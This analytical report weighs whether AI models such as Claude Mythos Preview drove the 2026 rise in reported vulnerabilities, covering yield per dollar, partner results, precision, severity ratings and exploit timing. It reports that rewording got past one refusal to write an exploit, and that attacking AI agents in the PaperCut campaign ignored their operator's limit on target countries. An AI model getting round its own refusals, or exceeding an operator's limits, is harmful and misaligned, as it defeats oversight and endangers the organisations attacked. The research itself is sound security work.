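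A company that uses a new model to search its own code can find hundreds of flaws and add very little to Epoch's count. Mozilla, one of the 21 organisations, assigns a single CVE to a group of bugs found by its own staff. In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 such bugs, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Some other browser makers issue no CVEs for bugs they find themselves.

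### Spending and yield

The number of flaws that a search finds depends on how much people spend and how much they get for it:

flaws found = spending × flaws found per dollar

A rise in the number of reported vulnerabilities doesn't by itself show that the model is better. Suppose a company spends $10,000 a month searching its code with an older model and finds 20 serious flaws. The next month it has a new model and finds 80.

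| Invented case | Spending | Flaws per $1,000 | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The month before | $10,000 | 2 | 20 |
| More money, no better model | $40,000 | 2 | 80 |
| Better model, same money | $10,000 | 8 | 80 |
| Some of each | $20,000 | 4 | 80 |

The company would publish the same number of CVEs in the last three cases. An outsider could tell them apart only by knowing how much the company had spent, and the Glasswing members haven't published that. Epoch AI noted that even if they did, the free credits make it unclear what price to use.

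Real searches don't follow the formula exactly, because the yield normally falls as the easy bugs run out. Four times the money should therefore buy less than four times as many flaws, which counts somewhat against money as the whole explanation for a large rise. But old code contains decades of mistakes, so the first thorough search with any good model will look impressive.

### What else changed in 2026

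OpenAI was paying for similar work. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April and started a programme for trusted partners on 7 May. Epoch counted OpenAI's Daybreak effort as another source of investment. These came too late to explain much of the rise in April, but they could have contributed in May and probably did later.

People were also finding flaws with publicly available models. In May Anthropic said that customers of Claude Security, its new code-scanning product, had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It added that Glasswing had prompted many other organisations to search their own code with public models. Some of the surge may therefore be due to the announcement of Mythos Preview rather than the model itself.

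Microsoft's case shows how hard it is to separate these causes. The company belonged to Glasswing but also had its own discovery system, MDASH, which CyberScoop (2026) named alongside Glasswing as a source of newly discovered flaws. Rapid7 (2026) counted 137 vulnerabilities in Microsoft's main monthly security release in May, and SANS (2026) counted 622 in July's. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each system contributed.

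More people were looking, too, especially after Glasswing expanded in June. Mozilla also noticed a significant increase in bug reports from outsiders.

Finally, CNAs changed what they recorded. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) found 6,420 more CVEs from January to April than forecasters had predicted in February. Two organisations accounted for over 4,300 of them. GitHub was giving CVE numbers to old advisories that had never had them, and VulnCheck was assigning numbers to flaws that no other CNA had claimed. GitHub's count rose to 4,313, from 785 in the same months of 2025. Gamblin concluded that the catalogue was covering more of the existing flaws and that software hadn't suddenly become less secure.

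This is a good reason to distrust the worldwide total but not Epoch's chart, whose 21 organisations exclude VulnCheck and include GitHub only for flaws in its own products. Empirical Security objected to choosing a group of CNAs, adding up their CVEs and declaring an AI spike, when only 24 of the 100 most prolific CNAs had sped up in the previous 18 months. But Epoch chose its group by a stated rule, which required each organisation to make widely used software or hardware, or run a major open-source project, and to have published at least 50 CVEs since 2020. Many of these organisations also had early access to Mythos Preview, so if AI was behind the rise, we would expect it to be steepest in this group.

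### The rise before April and after May

The timing fits Mythos Preview less well than the chart suggests. Across all organisations, 2,926 high and critical CVEs were published in March, before the announcement, and 2,561 in April. Glasswing members had been using the model for several weeks by 7 April, which may have added to the March count. But *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* (Poleg, 2026), which covers twenty large vendors, shows the rise already under way in February. That is probably too early for Mythos Preview to be the cause, although Mozilla was by then working through bugs found by Opus 4.6.

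The counts then kept growing for months. The table shows the combined number of high and critical CVEs in Epoch's worldwide data. That total averaged about 1,634 a month in 2025.

| Month in 2026 | High and critical CVEs, all organisations | Above the 2025 average |
|---|---|---|
| January | 2,035 | 25% |
| February | 1,905 | 17% |
| March | 2,926 | 79% |
| April | 2,561 | 57% |
| May | 3,247 | 99% |
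| June | 4,125 | 152% |
| July | 5,421 | 232% |
| August | 7,045 | 331% |
| September | 7,748 | 374% |
| October | 8,492 | 420% |
| November | 7,995 | 389% |

The dip in November may not be real. The total for all severities rose slightly, from 17,001 to 17,223, and 1,493 of the November records had no severity score, compared with 866 in October.

Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) put the June figure for the 21 organisations alone at around 1,500. Epoch later revised this to about 1,550 and estimated about 2,500 for July, roughly five times the highest monthly count before the announcement.

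Changes in record-keeping can't easily explain growth on this scale. In May, Gamblin projected 5,593 CVEs of all severities for November, assuming CNAs carried on as they were, but the actual number was three times that. Gamblin also expected GitHub's work on old advisories to level off. If minor old advisories had driven the later growth, the proportion of serious flaws should have fallen, but it rose from 41% in 2025 to 46% in November.

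AI-assisted searching is the most plausible cause of the later growth, but it's much harder to attribute it to Mythos Preview. Some of July's records must be flaws that partners found with that model in April. By July, however, Anthropic had released Mythos 5, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, and many more organisations were searching. The later counts therefore strengthen the case that AI changed vulnerability discovery in 2026, but they are increasingly weak evidence of Mythos Preview's own effect.

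Counting the flaws openly credited to AI doesn't help much in explaining the surge. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, combined two lists and found 1,061 AI-assisted discoveries from the first half of the year. The worldwide total of reported vulnerabilities was about 10,700 higher in those months than in the previous six, so the credited flaws could account for at most a tenth of the increase. But many AI-assisted discoveries are never credited as such. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only Anthropic's own work on open-source software, not what companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

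### Mozilla's before and after

The Glasswing members knew what they had searched and how, so their reports could in principle separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money. Mozilla gave the most detailed account. Its *The zero-days are numbered* reported that a search with Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148, and that an early version of Mythos Preview then identified 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Anthropic has presented this as a more than tenfold improvement, but the two searches differed in much more than the model.

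| | Opus 4.6, Firefox 148 | Mythos Preview, Firefox 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla's engineers |
| Scaffold | Anthropic's | Mozilla's own, built on its existing testing systems |
| Published effort | Two weeks, nearly 6,000 C++ files | No figures for time or computing |
| Security bugs | 22 | 271 |

Ben Asher and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 search, starting with Firefox's JavaScript engine before moving to other areas. They submitted 112 reports, of which 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities. After fixing these, Mozilla built its own scaffold, which could write and run tests to check whether a suspected bug was real. Its engineers first used Opus 4.6 to look for ways out of the browser's sandbox, watching the model work and adjusting the prompts. They then ran many copies in parallel, each searching one file, and added systems to remove duplicates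 and track fixes.

So Mozilla already had a working search system when it received Mythos Preview, and had learned how to use it. It also had more people working on the search, with over 100 contributing code and others checking reports, running the system and managing releases. The comparison of 22 with 271 therefore doesn't hold effort constant, and the tenfold difference can't measure the model alone.

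Mythos Preview had one disadvantage in this comparison, because it searched after Opus 4.6, when Mozilla had already fixed many of the bugs the older model could find. A fair comparison would start both models on the same code, with none of those bugs fixed.

Mozilla's breakdown of its April fixes gives a slightly better comparison, because it ran Mythos Preview and other models in the same system. Besides the 271 bugs from Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 41 that outsiders had reported and 111 that it had found internally. It said the 111 were split roughly into thirds between Mythos Preview, other models, and older techniques such as automated testing with random inputs. That makes about 308 bugs from Mythos Preview and 37 from other models. But Mozilla hasn't said how long it ran each model, and it had an obvious reason to give most of the work to the new one.

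Mozilla credits both much more capable models and its own "dramatically improved" techniques for using them. It also said that swapping in a better model improved every stage, from finding possible bugs to demonstrating and explaining them. This is the best testimony that the model mattered, since Mozilla had used the same system with an older model, but Mozilla gave no numbers.

The kinds of bugs found also don't show whether the model or the money caused the surge. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low, and published examples that had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years. But Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* that his team hadn't seen any bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. A new class of flaw would have suggested that the model could do something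 its predecessors couldn't, but hundreds of familiar ones could come from either a better model or a longer search.

### The other partners

Palo Alto Networks used several companies' models together and did a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Resilient Cyber, an industry newsletter, reported that the company found seven times its usual monthly number of vulnerabilities. Both results compare the models with the company's normal methods, not with an older model.

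Amazon Web Services compared Mythos Preview favourably with its predecessors. Amazon's code is heavily tested, so the improvement is harder to attribute to easy bugs that nobody had looked for. But the company's account doesn't give the number of flaws found or the budget. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so it has a commercial interest in praising them.

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. It tried Mythos Preview on 50 of its code repositories. Resilient Cyber reported that Cloudflare judged the model "not just a refinement of what came before". Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast. But that is a rate per week or month, so it could rise tenfold if a company ran ten times as many searches.

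### What Glasswing has published since

Anthropic promised a 90-day report by 6 July. The company published an update on 22 May, about halfway to the deadline, and doesn't appear to have issued a separate report in July. In the May update, Anthropic said that it and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. For comparison, the organisations in Epoch's dataset together published about 19,600 CVEs with those ratings in 2025.

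According to the update, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in Anthropic's own search of over 1,000 open-source projects, and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed 1,094 as real and high or critical. Anthropic therefore expected a final total of nearly 3,900 confirmed high or critical flaws if the model found nothing more.

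By the same day, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had patched 97 of them. By 2 November, it had reported about three times as many, and projects had patched about six and a half times as many. The number of possible flaws had grown to 37,966, though Anthropic still didn't separate Mythos Preview's findings from those of other Claude models.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found an even smaller number of public CVEs credited to Anthropic, 442 by early November, or about 0.5% of the year's total. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's own open-source work caused the worldwide surge, but it doesn't rule out a large effect from its partners, for the reason Cornelißen gave.

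Garrity checked Anthropic's ledger after its August update and found that 18 of the flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. According to VulnCheck, AISLE had found at least one of them and supplied the fix. Others could therefore have found some of the same flaws as Anthropic's models at about the same time. The overlap may well be larger, since nobody outside Anthropic can compare their discoveries with the flaws that are still secret.

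### The comparison nobody has published

To separate the model's effect from the money's, researchers would have to run an older model on the new budget, which is $40,000 in the invented example. If the older model also found 80 flaws, the money would explain the whole increase. If it found 25, the new model would explain most of it.

A fair test would give the models the same untouched code and the same scaffold. Reviewers would need to confirm the flaws without knowing which model had reported them, and count duplicates once. The researchers would also need to try several budgets, because a cheap model might be ahead after $1,000 and then stop finding anything new, while an expensive one kept finding more. Counting the flaws that only one model found would show whether the better model finds flaws the other misses or only finds the same ones sooner.

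Nobody appears to have published a test that meets all these conditions. XBOW compared models at equal cost, but on known flaws in web applications. Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test comes closest to a direct comparison on source code. Mythos Preview scored higher than Opus 4.8, which supports the idea that the model made a difference, but the scores measure success rates rather than flaws found per dollar.

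Mozilla could run a good version of the experiment fairly easily, since it says that changing the model in its system is trivial. It could take the Firefox code from before the Mythos fixes, give Opus 4.6 the same computing budget that Mythos Preview had, and count how many of the 271 bugs it found. Opus 4.6 came out before those fixes, so they weren't in its training data, and it couldn't look them up without internet access. Mozilla would also have to count any bugs that Opus 4.6 found and Mythos Preview had missed, or the test would favour Mythos Preview.

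## Does it save human checking time?

Somebody has to check the flaws a model reports, so a new model that finds no more flaws than an older one can still be useful if it saves checking time. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and prioritized better.

A model's precision is the share of its reports that are real. Suppose a security team has 400 hours a month and needs four hours to check a report. It can check 100 reports a month, whichever model wrote them. At 20% precision, the team confirms 20 real flaws, or one for every 20 hours of checking. Raising precision to 80% increases that to 80 flaws, or one every five hours. A model that produced ten times as many reports at 20% precision wouldn't help, because the team could still check only 100.

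Checking is a bottleneck. Anthropic wrote in May that software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Some maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly.

The savings shrink as precision rises, though. In the example, going from 20% to 80% saves 15 hours per real flaw, but going from 80% to 95% saves less than one hour. The benefit of a new model therefore depends on how many false alarms the old one raised. For memory errors, which AddressSanitizer can confirm, the old one already raised almost none. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 of Opus 4.6's Firefox reports described real bugs, though most weren't vulnerabilities.

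### Checking a report by running it

Vague bug reports take up a lot of reviewers' time because somebody has to investigate each one. According to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), a model asked to find bugs will report some whether or not the code has any, and will hedge them with words like "potentially".

Mythos Preview could do much of the checking itself, by running code to test each suspected vulnerability and revising its theory when a test failed. A reviewer who receives a working demonstration can run it instead of reading the code to reconstruct the argument.

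The demonstration doesn't have to be a full exploit. Mozilla generally rates a bug's severity without building one. It rates certain kinds of crash as high severity, assuming an attacker could exploit them with enough effort. Its early experiments, in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read the code, produced too many false positives to be practical. That changed with its test-running scaffold, which already worked with Opus 4.6. Skill at building exploits should matter more for logic bugs, which often cause no crash.

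Exploits can also show which minor flaws matter. Two flaws can each look minor but together give an attacker control, for instance if one reveals the memory address an attacker needs to exploit the other. If a model combines them into a working exploit, developers know that at least one needs fixing soon.

Cloudflare said that other leading models, run in the same scaffold, found a fair number of the same bugs as Mythos Preview, but typically stopped after describing an interesting flaw, without establishing whether anyone could exploit it. This is the best evidence for Epoch's explanation because it compares models under similar conditions, but Cloudflare gave no figures.

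The method fails when the model won't build the demonstration. In one codebase, Mythos Preview confirmed several serious memory bugs but then refused to write an exploit. It gave a different answer when Cloudflare reworded the request. A missing exploit is also poor evidence that a flaw is harmless, since the model may have tried to build one and failed.

### What Cloudflare and Tenable saw

Cloudflare reported fewer hedged findings, clearer reproduction steps, and less work to decide whether to fix or dismiss each finding. It designed its scaffold to over-report at first. A separate agent then tried to disprove each finding, and another checked whether an attacker could reach flaws in shared code from outside. The quality of the findings that reached reviewers was therefore partly due to these filters. Anthropic said that Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that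 of human testers, but neither company's account gives the rate.

Anthropic also quoted XBOW's praise for the model's "absolutely unprecedented precision". Ziegler used "precision" to describe how few tokens the model needed to locate a flaw, and his figures don't show what share of the flaws it reported were real.

Tenable, a security company in Project Glasswing, found the model's raw output noisy and in need of heavy validation. *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes more than 500 hours of testing by 11 experts. Only a fraction of the findings proved to be "true exposures", a stricter standard than being a real bug. The number of findings and their severity rankings varied by as much as 30% between runs with the same prompt. Tenable sells conventional security tools, which it recommends keeping at the core of any programme.

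Tenable's internal security team gave a more favourable account in *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). The team's scaffold sent analysts only the findings that came with a reproducible demonstration, and put the rest in a separate queue. A large share of the candidates failed validation. The two accounts are compatible, because the scaffold can use computing time to remove false alarms that analysts would otherwise have to check.

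The computing time for one engineer's runs in June cost about $41,700 at Mythos 5 prices, which are lower than those for Mythos Preview. Tenable still needed its most senior people to describe the likely attacks beforehand and judge the results. It said the system made one such expert as productive as five, but didn't publish the hours behind that estimate.

### How good are the severity ratings?

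Reviewers also have to decide which real flaws to fix first. In April, Anthropic's expert contractors checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%.

A larger dataset shows a weakness that those averages don't. By 2 November, Anthropic could compare Claude's ratings with those of outside security firms for 1,868 flaws. The overall figures were almost the same as in April, at 88.0% and 97.9%, though the flaws were found by several Claude models.

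| Claude's rating | Flaws | Firms agreed | Firms rated it higher | Firms rated it lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 302 | 170 (56%) | – | 132 |
| High | 1,128 | 1,079 (96%) | 14 | 35 |
| Medium | 404 | 367 (91%) | 35 | 2 |
| Low | 34 | 27 (79%) | 7 | – |

The firms upheld only 56% of Claude's critical ratings, which a busy team would check first, and lowered most of the others by a single level. But Claude had given a critical rating to 170 of the 189 flaws that the firms considered critical, so a team that started with those ratings would have missed few of the worst flaws.

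Being within one level 98% of the time is little evidence of skill. The firms rated about two thirds of these flaws high, so labelling every flaw "high" would have been within one level 97% of the time. But it would have matched the firms' ratings exactly only 65% of the time, so the 88% exact agreement does show some skill.

The comparison also covers only flaws that Anthropic had reported or planned to report, and the company gives priority to severe ones. The May figures aren't filtered this way. Of the findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and reviewers had checked, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical. That means 69% of the real flaws kept a high or critical rating, compared with 96% in the November data. Newer models may be better at rating flaws, but the selection probably explains part of the difference.

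The model did worse when its severity ratings were compared with independent scores and the software maintainers' own assessments. In September, Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reported an analysis by Echo, a software supply-chain company, of figures Anthropic had published on its dashboard on 22 May. Of the 27 flaws with CVEs, Mythos Preview had rated eight critical, but only one kept that rating. The ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws, and the model's was too high for 13 of those.

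For example, the model rated a flaw in Temporal, a system for running automated workflows, as critical. The flaw could let an attacker interfere with other users' workflows, but Temporal's maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. The model also rated a flaw in the storage software MinIO as critical. An outside firm lowered this to high, and MinIO lowered it to medium, because the attacker would need a token with full administrative rights and could then only read data. A working exploit wouldn't have settled either dispute, because it wouldn't show whether an attacker is likely to have the access required.

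The 27 flaws are a small sample and were among the first to become public, so they may not be typical. But the larger dataset also shows too many critical ratings, and Ziegler found that the model overstated the practical relevance of its findings. Garrity pointed out that Anthropic's ledger doesn't include the measurements behind its severity ratings, which makes it hard for outsiders to see what went wrong.

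None of these figures includes an older model for comparison, so they can't show whether Mythos Preview ranks flaws better than its predecessors, as Epoch believed.

### The growing backlog

Echo's analysis also showed that people outside Anthropic had examined little of the model's output. By 22 May, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and found that 1,726 of the 1,900 (90.8%) were real.

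Help Net Security's headline slightly overstates the data, because Anthropic had sent another 1,129 findings straight to maintainers, who may have checked some of them. That still left about 20,000 unchecked findings. Echo warned that the 1,900 checked findings were unlikely to be a random sample, so the rest could contain a much larger share of false positives.

The 90.8% figure also counts some reports that take time to check but don't help a maintainer. Anthropic includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code.

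By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real. But the number of possible flaws with no outside review had grown from about 21,000 to about 31,600, a count that now included flaws reported by other Claude models. High precision means reviewers spend less time on false findings, but the backlog still grows if the models produce findings faster than people can check them.

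Anthropic has passed some of the checking on to maintainers. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November, 3,225 went to them directly, without an outside review. In May, the company said it did this when maintainers asked, but its November description no longer limits the practice to such requests. The checking can take a project substantial time, as when curl's security team spent several hours on five "confirmed" vulnerabilities and accepted one.

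### Precise, but missing most flaws

A model that reports only its surest findings can have high precision but low recall, which is the share of real flaws that it finds. If a program has 100 flaws and a model reports ten, nine of them real, its precision is 90% and its recall is 9%. Requiring a working demonstration tends to raise precision and lower recall, because it removes false alarms along with any real flaws that the model can't demonstrate. The small models that flagged repaired code in AISLE's test had the opposite problem of raising false alarms.

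Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) measured both quantities in August. It tested models on finding insecure direct object references, a common access-control flaw. For example, a website might show a customer's invoice at an address ending in 1041. If the customer changes the number to 1042 and sees someone else's invoice, the site has failed to check who owns it. To find such a flaw, a model has to detect that a check is missing, and there is no crash to confirm the finding.

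Human reviewers had identified 144 real flaws of this kind in four codebases. Mythos found 20 of them, a recall of 13.9%. Its precision was 80.0%, which implies about five false alarms. It ranked fifth for precision and fifteenth for recall among the 17 configurations without Semgrep's own scaffold.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% |
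| Mythos, in Claude Security | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |

This isn't a fair ranking of the models. Semgrep could use Mythos only inside Anthropic's Claude Security, a scaffold that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. The choice of scaffold can greatly affect results. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall, for example, varied by a factor of 6.5 across three scaffolds. Semgrep scored Mythos's answers with a language model but scored the other models' answers with fixed matching rules. Semgrep also sells a competing product.

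The recall figures may not all be based on the same number of flaws. GPT-5.6 Terra's 29.4% matches 35 out of 119 flaws, but no whole number out of 144 gives that percentage. Semgrep may have tested some models on fewer flaws, or averaged several runs.

The test probably didn't involve Mythos Preview either. On 21 August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Claude Security scans now ran on Mythos 5. Semgrep published its results four days later and didn't say which version it had used.

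The benchmark is still relevant to Epoch's argument because the precision figures are so similar. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* reports that 78% of Claude's IDOR findings in the company's first study were false positives, a precision of 22%. In August, all 17 configurations had a precision between 68% and 89%. The studies used different methods, but they suggest that most leading models now save time on false alarms.

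Low recall limits that saving, because people still have to look for what the model missed. Repeating the search reduces how much it misses. Tenable found that each pass over the same code turned up about half as many new issues as the one before, so if the first pass found half of the flaws the model is capable of finding, three passes would find about seven eighths of them. But a team can't tell from the model's reports how many other flaws remain.

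## What wider access has meant for attackers and defenders

Epoch AI ended its review by forecasting that if abilities like Mythos Preview's became widely available, software owners would have to patch much faster to prevent "a big increase in successful cyberattacks". The forecast mainly concerns N-days, which are vulnerabilities that are already publicly known, because an attacker needs only an exploit to use one, and Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in writing exploits.

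### The patch gap

A patch protects the machines that install it, but it also shows attackers how to target those that don't. Anyone can compare the software before and after the fix. For example, if the new version checks the length of a name before copying it, the old version evidently didn't. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and its installation on a given machine.

Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take specialists weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) recall in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it exploited. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. Software owners are also slow to apply patches. Poireault (2026) reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that they take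 a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit.

Faster exploit development makes the biggest difference to organisations that patch promptly. If attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, an organisation that patches after 87 days is vulnerable to it for 57 days, and one that patches after 14 days is never vulnerable. If attackers need only one day, the slow organisation is vulnerable for 86 days, about 50% longer, while the prompt one is vulnerable for 13 days instead of none.

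### From patch to exploit in hours

Xiao and colleagues, all at Anthropic, published their study on 8 June, too late for Epoch to include in its index. They gave Claude models recent security patches and measured how many the models could turn into exploits.

Eighteen of the patches were for Firefox's JavaScript engine. For each one, a model received the changed lines of code, Mozilla's severity rating and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It didn't receive Mozilla's description of the flaw or the test that came with the patch, which could have shown how to trigger it. The model first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one, to prove it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a secret file the engine shouldn't be able to reach.

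The other 21 patches fixed flaws in the Windows kernel. Microsoft keeps the source code secret, so the models worked from the compiled programs, an automatic reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short public advisory. The goal was to give an ordinary user account full control of the machine. All these flaws dated from January and February 2026, after the models' training data ended. The models had three attempts at each task.

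| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger the Firefox flaw | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Build a working Firefox exploit | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Trigger the Windows flaw | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Take full control of Windows | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Mythos Preview had only a modest lead in triggering flaws but a large one in exploiting them, as in the tests Epoch had used. It beat Opus 4.8 even though Opus 4.8 was newer, having come out in late May. Mythos Preview was also more consistent: when Xiao and colleagues gave the models 50 attempts to trigger each Firefox flaw, it succeeded every time on seven flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so on one.

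Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. For the patches in the study, Mozilla had published the corrected source code a median of 19 days before releasing the Firefox version that contained it. Users could do nothing in that time because there was no update to install. Mozilla has since started releasing its small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

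The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which is relatively quick, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculated that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the update.

Microsoft had labelled 14 of the 21 Windows flaws "Exploitation Less Likely" or "Exploitation Unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of the 14, and took full control of Windows through one labelled "Exploitation Unlikely". Owners who postpone a patch because an exploit looks difficult may need to reconsider, although a crash alone doesn't prove that Microsoft's label was wrong.

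None of these exploits is a complete attack. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, without the browser's outer defences, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run code on the machine. A real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Xiao and colleagues wrote that a lone operator could now do the work with "no specialized expertise", but their own experts had prepared the test machines, the tools and the reconstructed code. Someone would have to do that preparation once before a novice could repeat the attack.

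### Who got access

The day after the study appeared, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, and Claude Mythos 5 for selected users. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, followed on 9 November. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

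Mythos 5 was only a little better at hacking than Mythos Preview. It scored 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI quoted Anthropic's description of it as "only modestly above Claude Mythos Preview" on tests of skills such as exploit development. The June releases therefore mattered mainly because they changed who could use such a model.

Even that access had limits. AI Brief's *Five Eyes warns advanced AI cyberattacks may be months away* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, mentions that the US restricted foreign nationals' use of Fable in June. Defenders gained more access in August, when Anthropic began using Mythos 5 in its code-scanning product, and again in October, when it expanded the Cyber Verification Program for security professionals.

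Epoch's forecast was about wide availability, and a model behind safeguards only partly meets that condition. An open-weight model would meet it fully, because users can download it and remove its safeguards. Based on the lag Barry estimated, an open-weight model as capable as Mythos Preview would not arrive until about October or November. Most of the available attack data come from before then.

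### What the attack data show

The two most useful datasets come from Google and VulnCheck. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reported its main figures. Garrity's VulnCheck data covers the first half of 2026. The monthly rates below are calculated from Google's totals.

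| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google: exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 (to August) |
| Google: exploited zero-days per month | 8 | 11 (to August) |
| Google: exploited "High Risk" flaws per month | 2.3 | 9.4 (to August) |
| VulnCheck: median time from CVE publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days (to June) |
| VulnCheck: exploited on or before the day of publication | 28.9% | 23.4% (to June) |

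Google's figures show that attackers exploited about two thirds more flaws per month in 2026 than in 2025, and about four times as many of the flaws that Google rates as high risk. Excluding zero-days, the number of exploited flaws rose from about 2.6 a month to 6.6, so N-day attacks grew faster than zero-day attacks. One would expect this if AI were helping attackers turn patches into exploits. But Google's researchers said only that such help was "possible", and the counts don't show which tools the attackers used.

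The number of published flaws also roughly doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, which gave attackers more to choose from. By August, attackers were known to have exploited about 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026. Epoch's CVE data imply about 48,000 flaws for 2025, which would put that year's share at around 0.26%. So attackers exploited more flaws, but not a larger share of them. But some of the newly catalogued flaws were old or minor, which lowers the share for 2026, and attackers will exploit some of this year's flaws later.

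VulnCheck's figures are less alarming. It recorded 495 newly exploited flaws of any age in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published CVEs rose by 45%. The median time to exploitation fell by a third, but attackers exploited only about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about the same as VulnCheck's figures for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194). The faster median must come from flaws that attackers first exploited in the second or third month after publication. If many attackers had been turning patches into exploits within hours, the number of flaws exploited in the first month should have risen.

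In VulnCheck's data, attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that AI found, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws. By then, 126 of Anthropic's findings had become public CVEs, and VulnCheck knew of attacks on only one.

Attackers have moved faster in other cases. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust, software for controlling computers remotely. According to Markovic, one group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more did within a week. This happened in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so attackers could already move that quickly without it.

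These numbers are all counts of flaws, not victims. A flaw that attackers use against one company counts the same as one they use against thousands, so the data aren't a direct test of Epoch's forecast of more successful attacks.

### Attacks that used AI

The zero-day exploit that Google announced in May let attackers bypass the second login step of a popular system administration tool. Google believed the attackers had developed it with AI, and said that discovering it might have prevented the mass attack they were planning. The attackers' own mistakes probably also interfered with the plan, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026). The case is good evidence that criminals were trying to use AI for zero-day attacks, but not that they could do so reliably.

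An attack on PaperCut, software for managing printers, went much further. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investors' newsletter, describes how one person set a few hundred AI agents to work on the attack on 31 August. The agents built a test lab, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier, and got a list of targets from an internet scanning service. They broke into their first real victim in under four hours.

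The main campaign began the next morning. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* reports that 11 organisations were compromised in 26 seconds and that the campaign reached 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries. Ezra and Zhang put the number of organisations at 395, about half of them schools. The agents ignored the operator's instruction to avoid 28 countries.

The PaperCut campaign is the best real-world support for Epoch's warning about patching. An organisation that patched within three days would have been safe, provided a fix was ready by then, but one that took 87 days would have been too late. Ezra and Zhang say the agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, however, so the campaign isn't evidence of what Mythos Preview added. It suggests that attackers don't need a model of Mythos Preview's class to exploit easier targets quickly.

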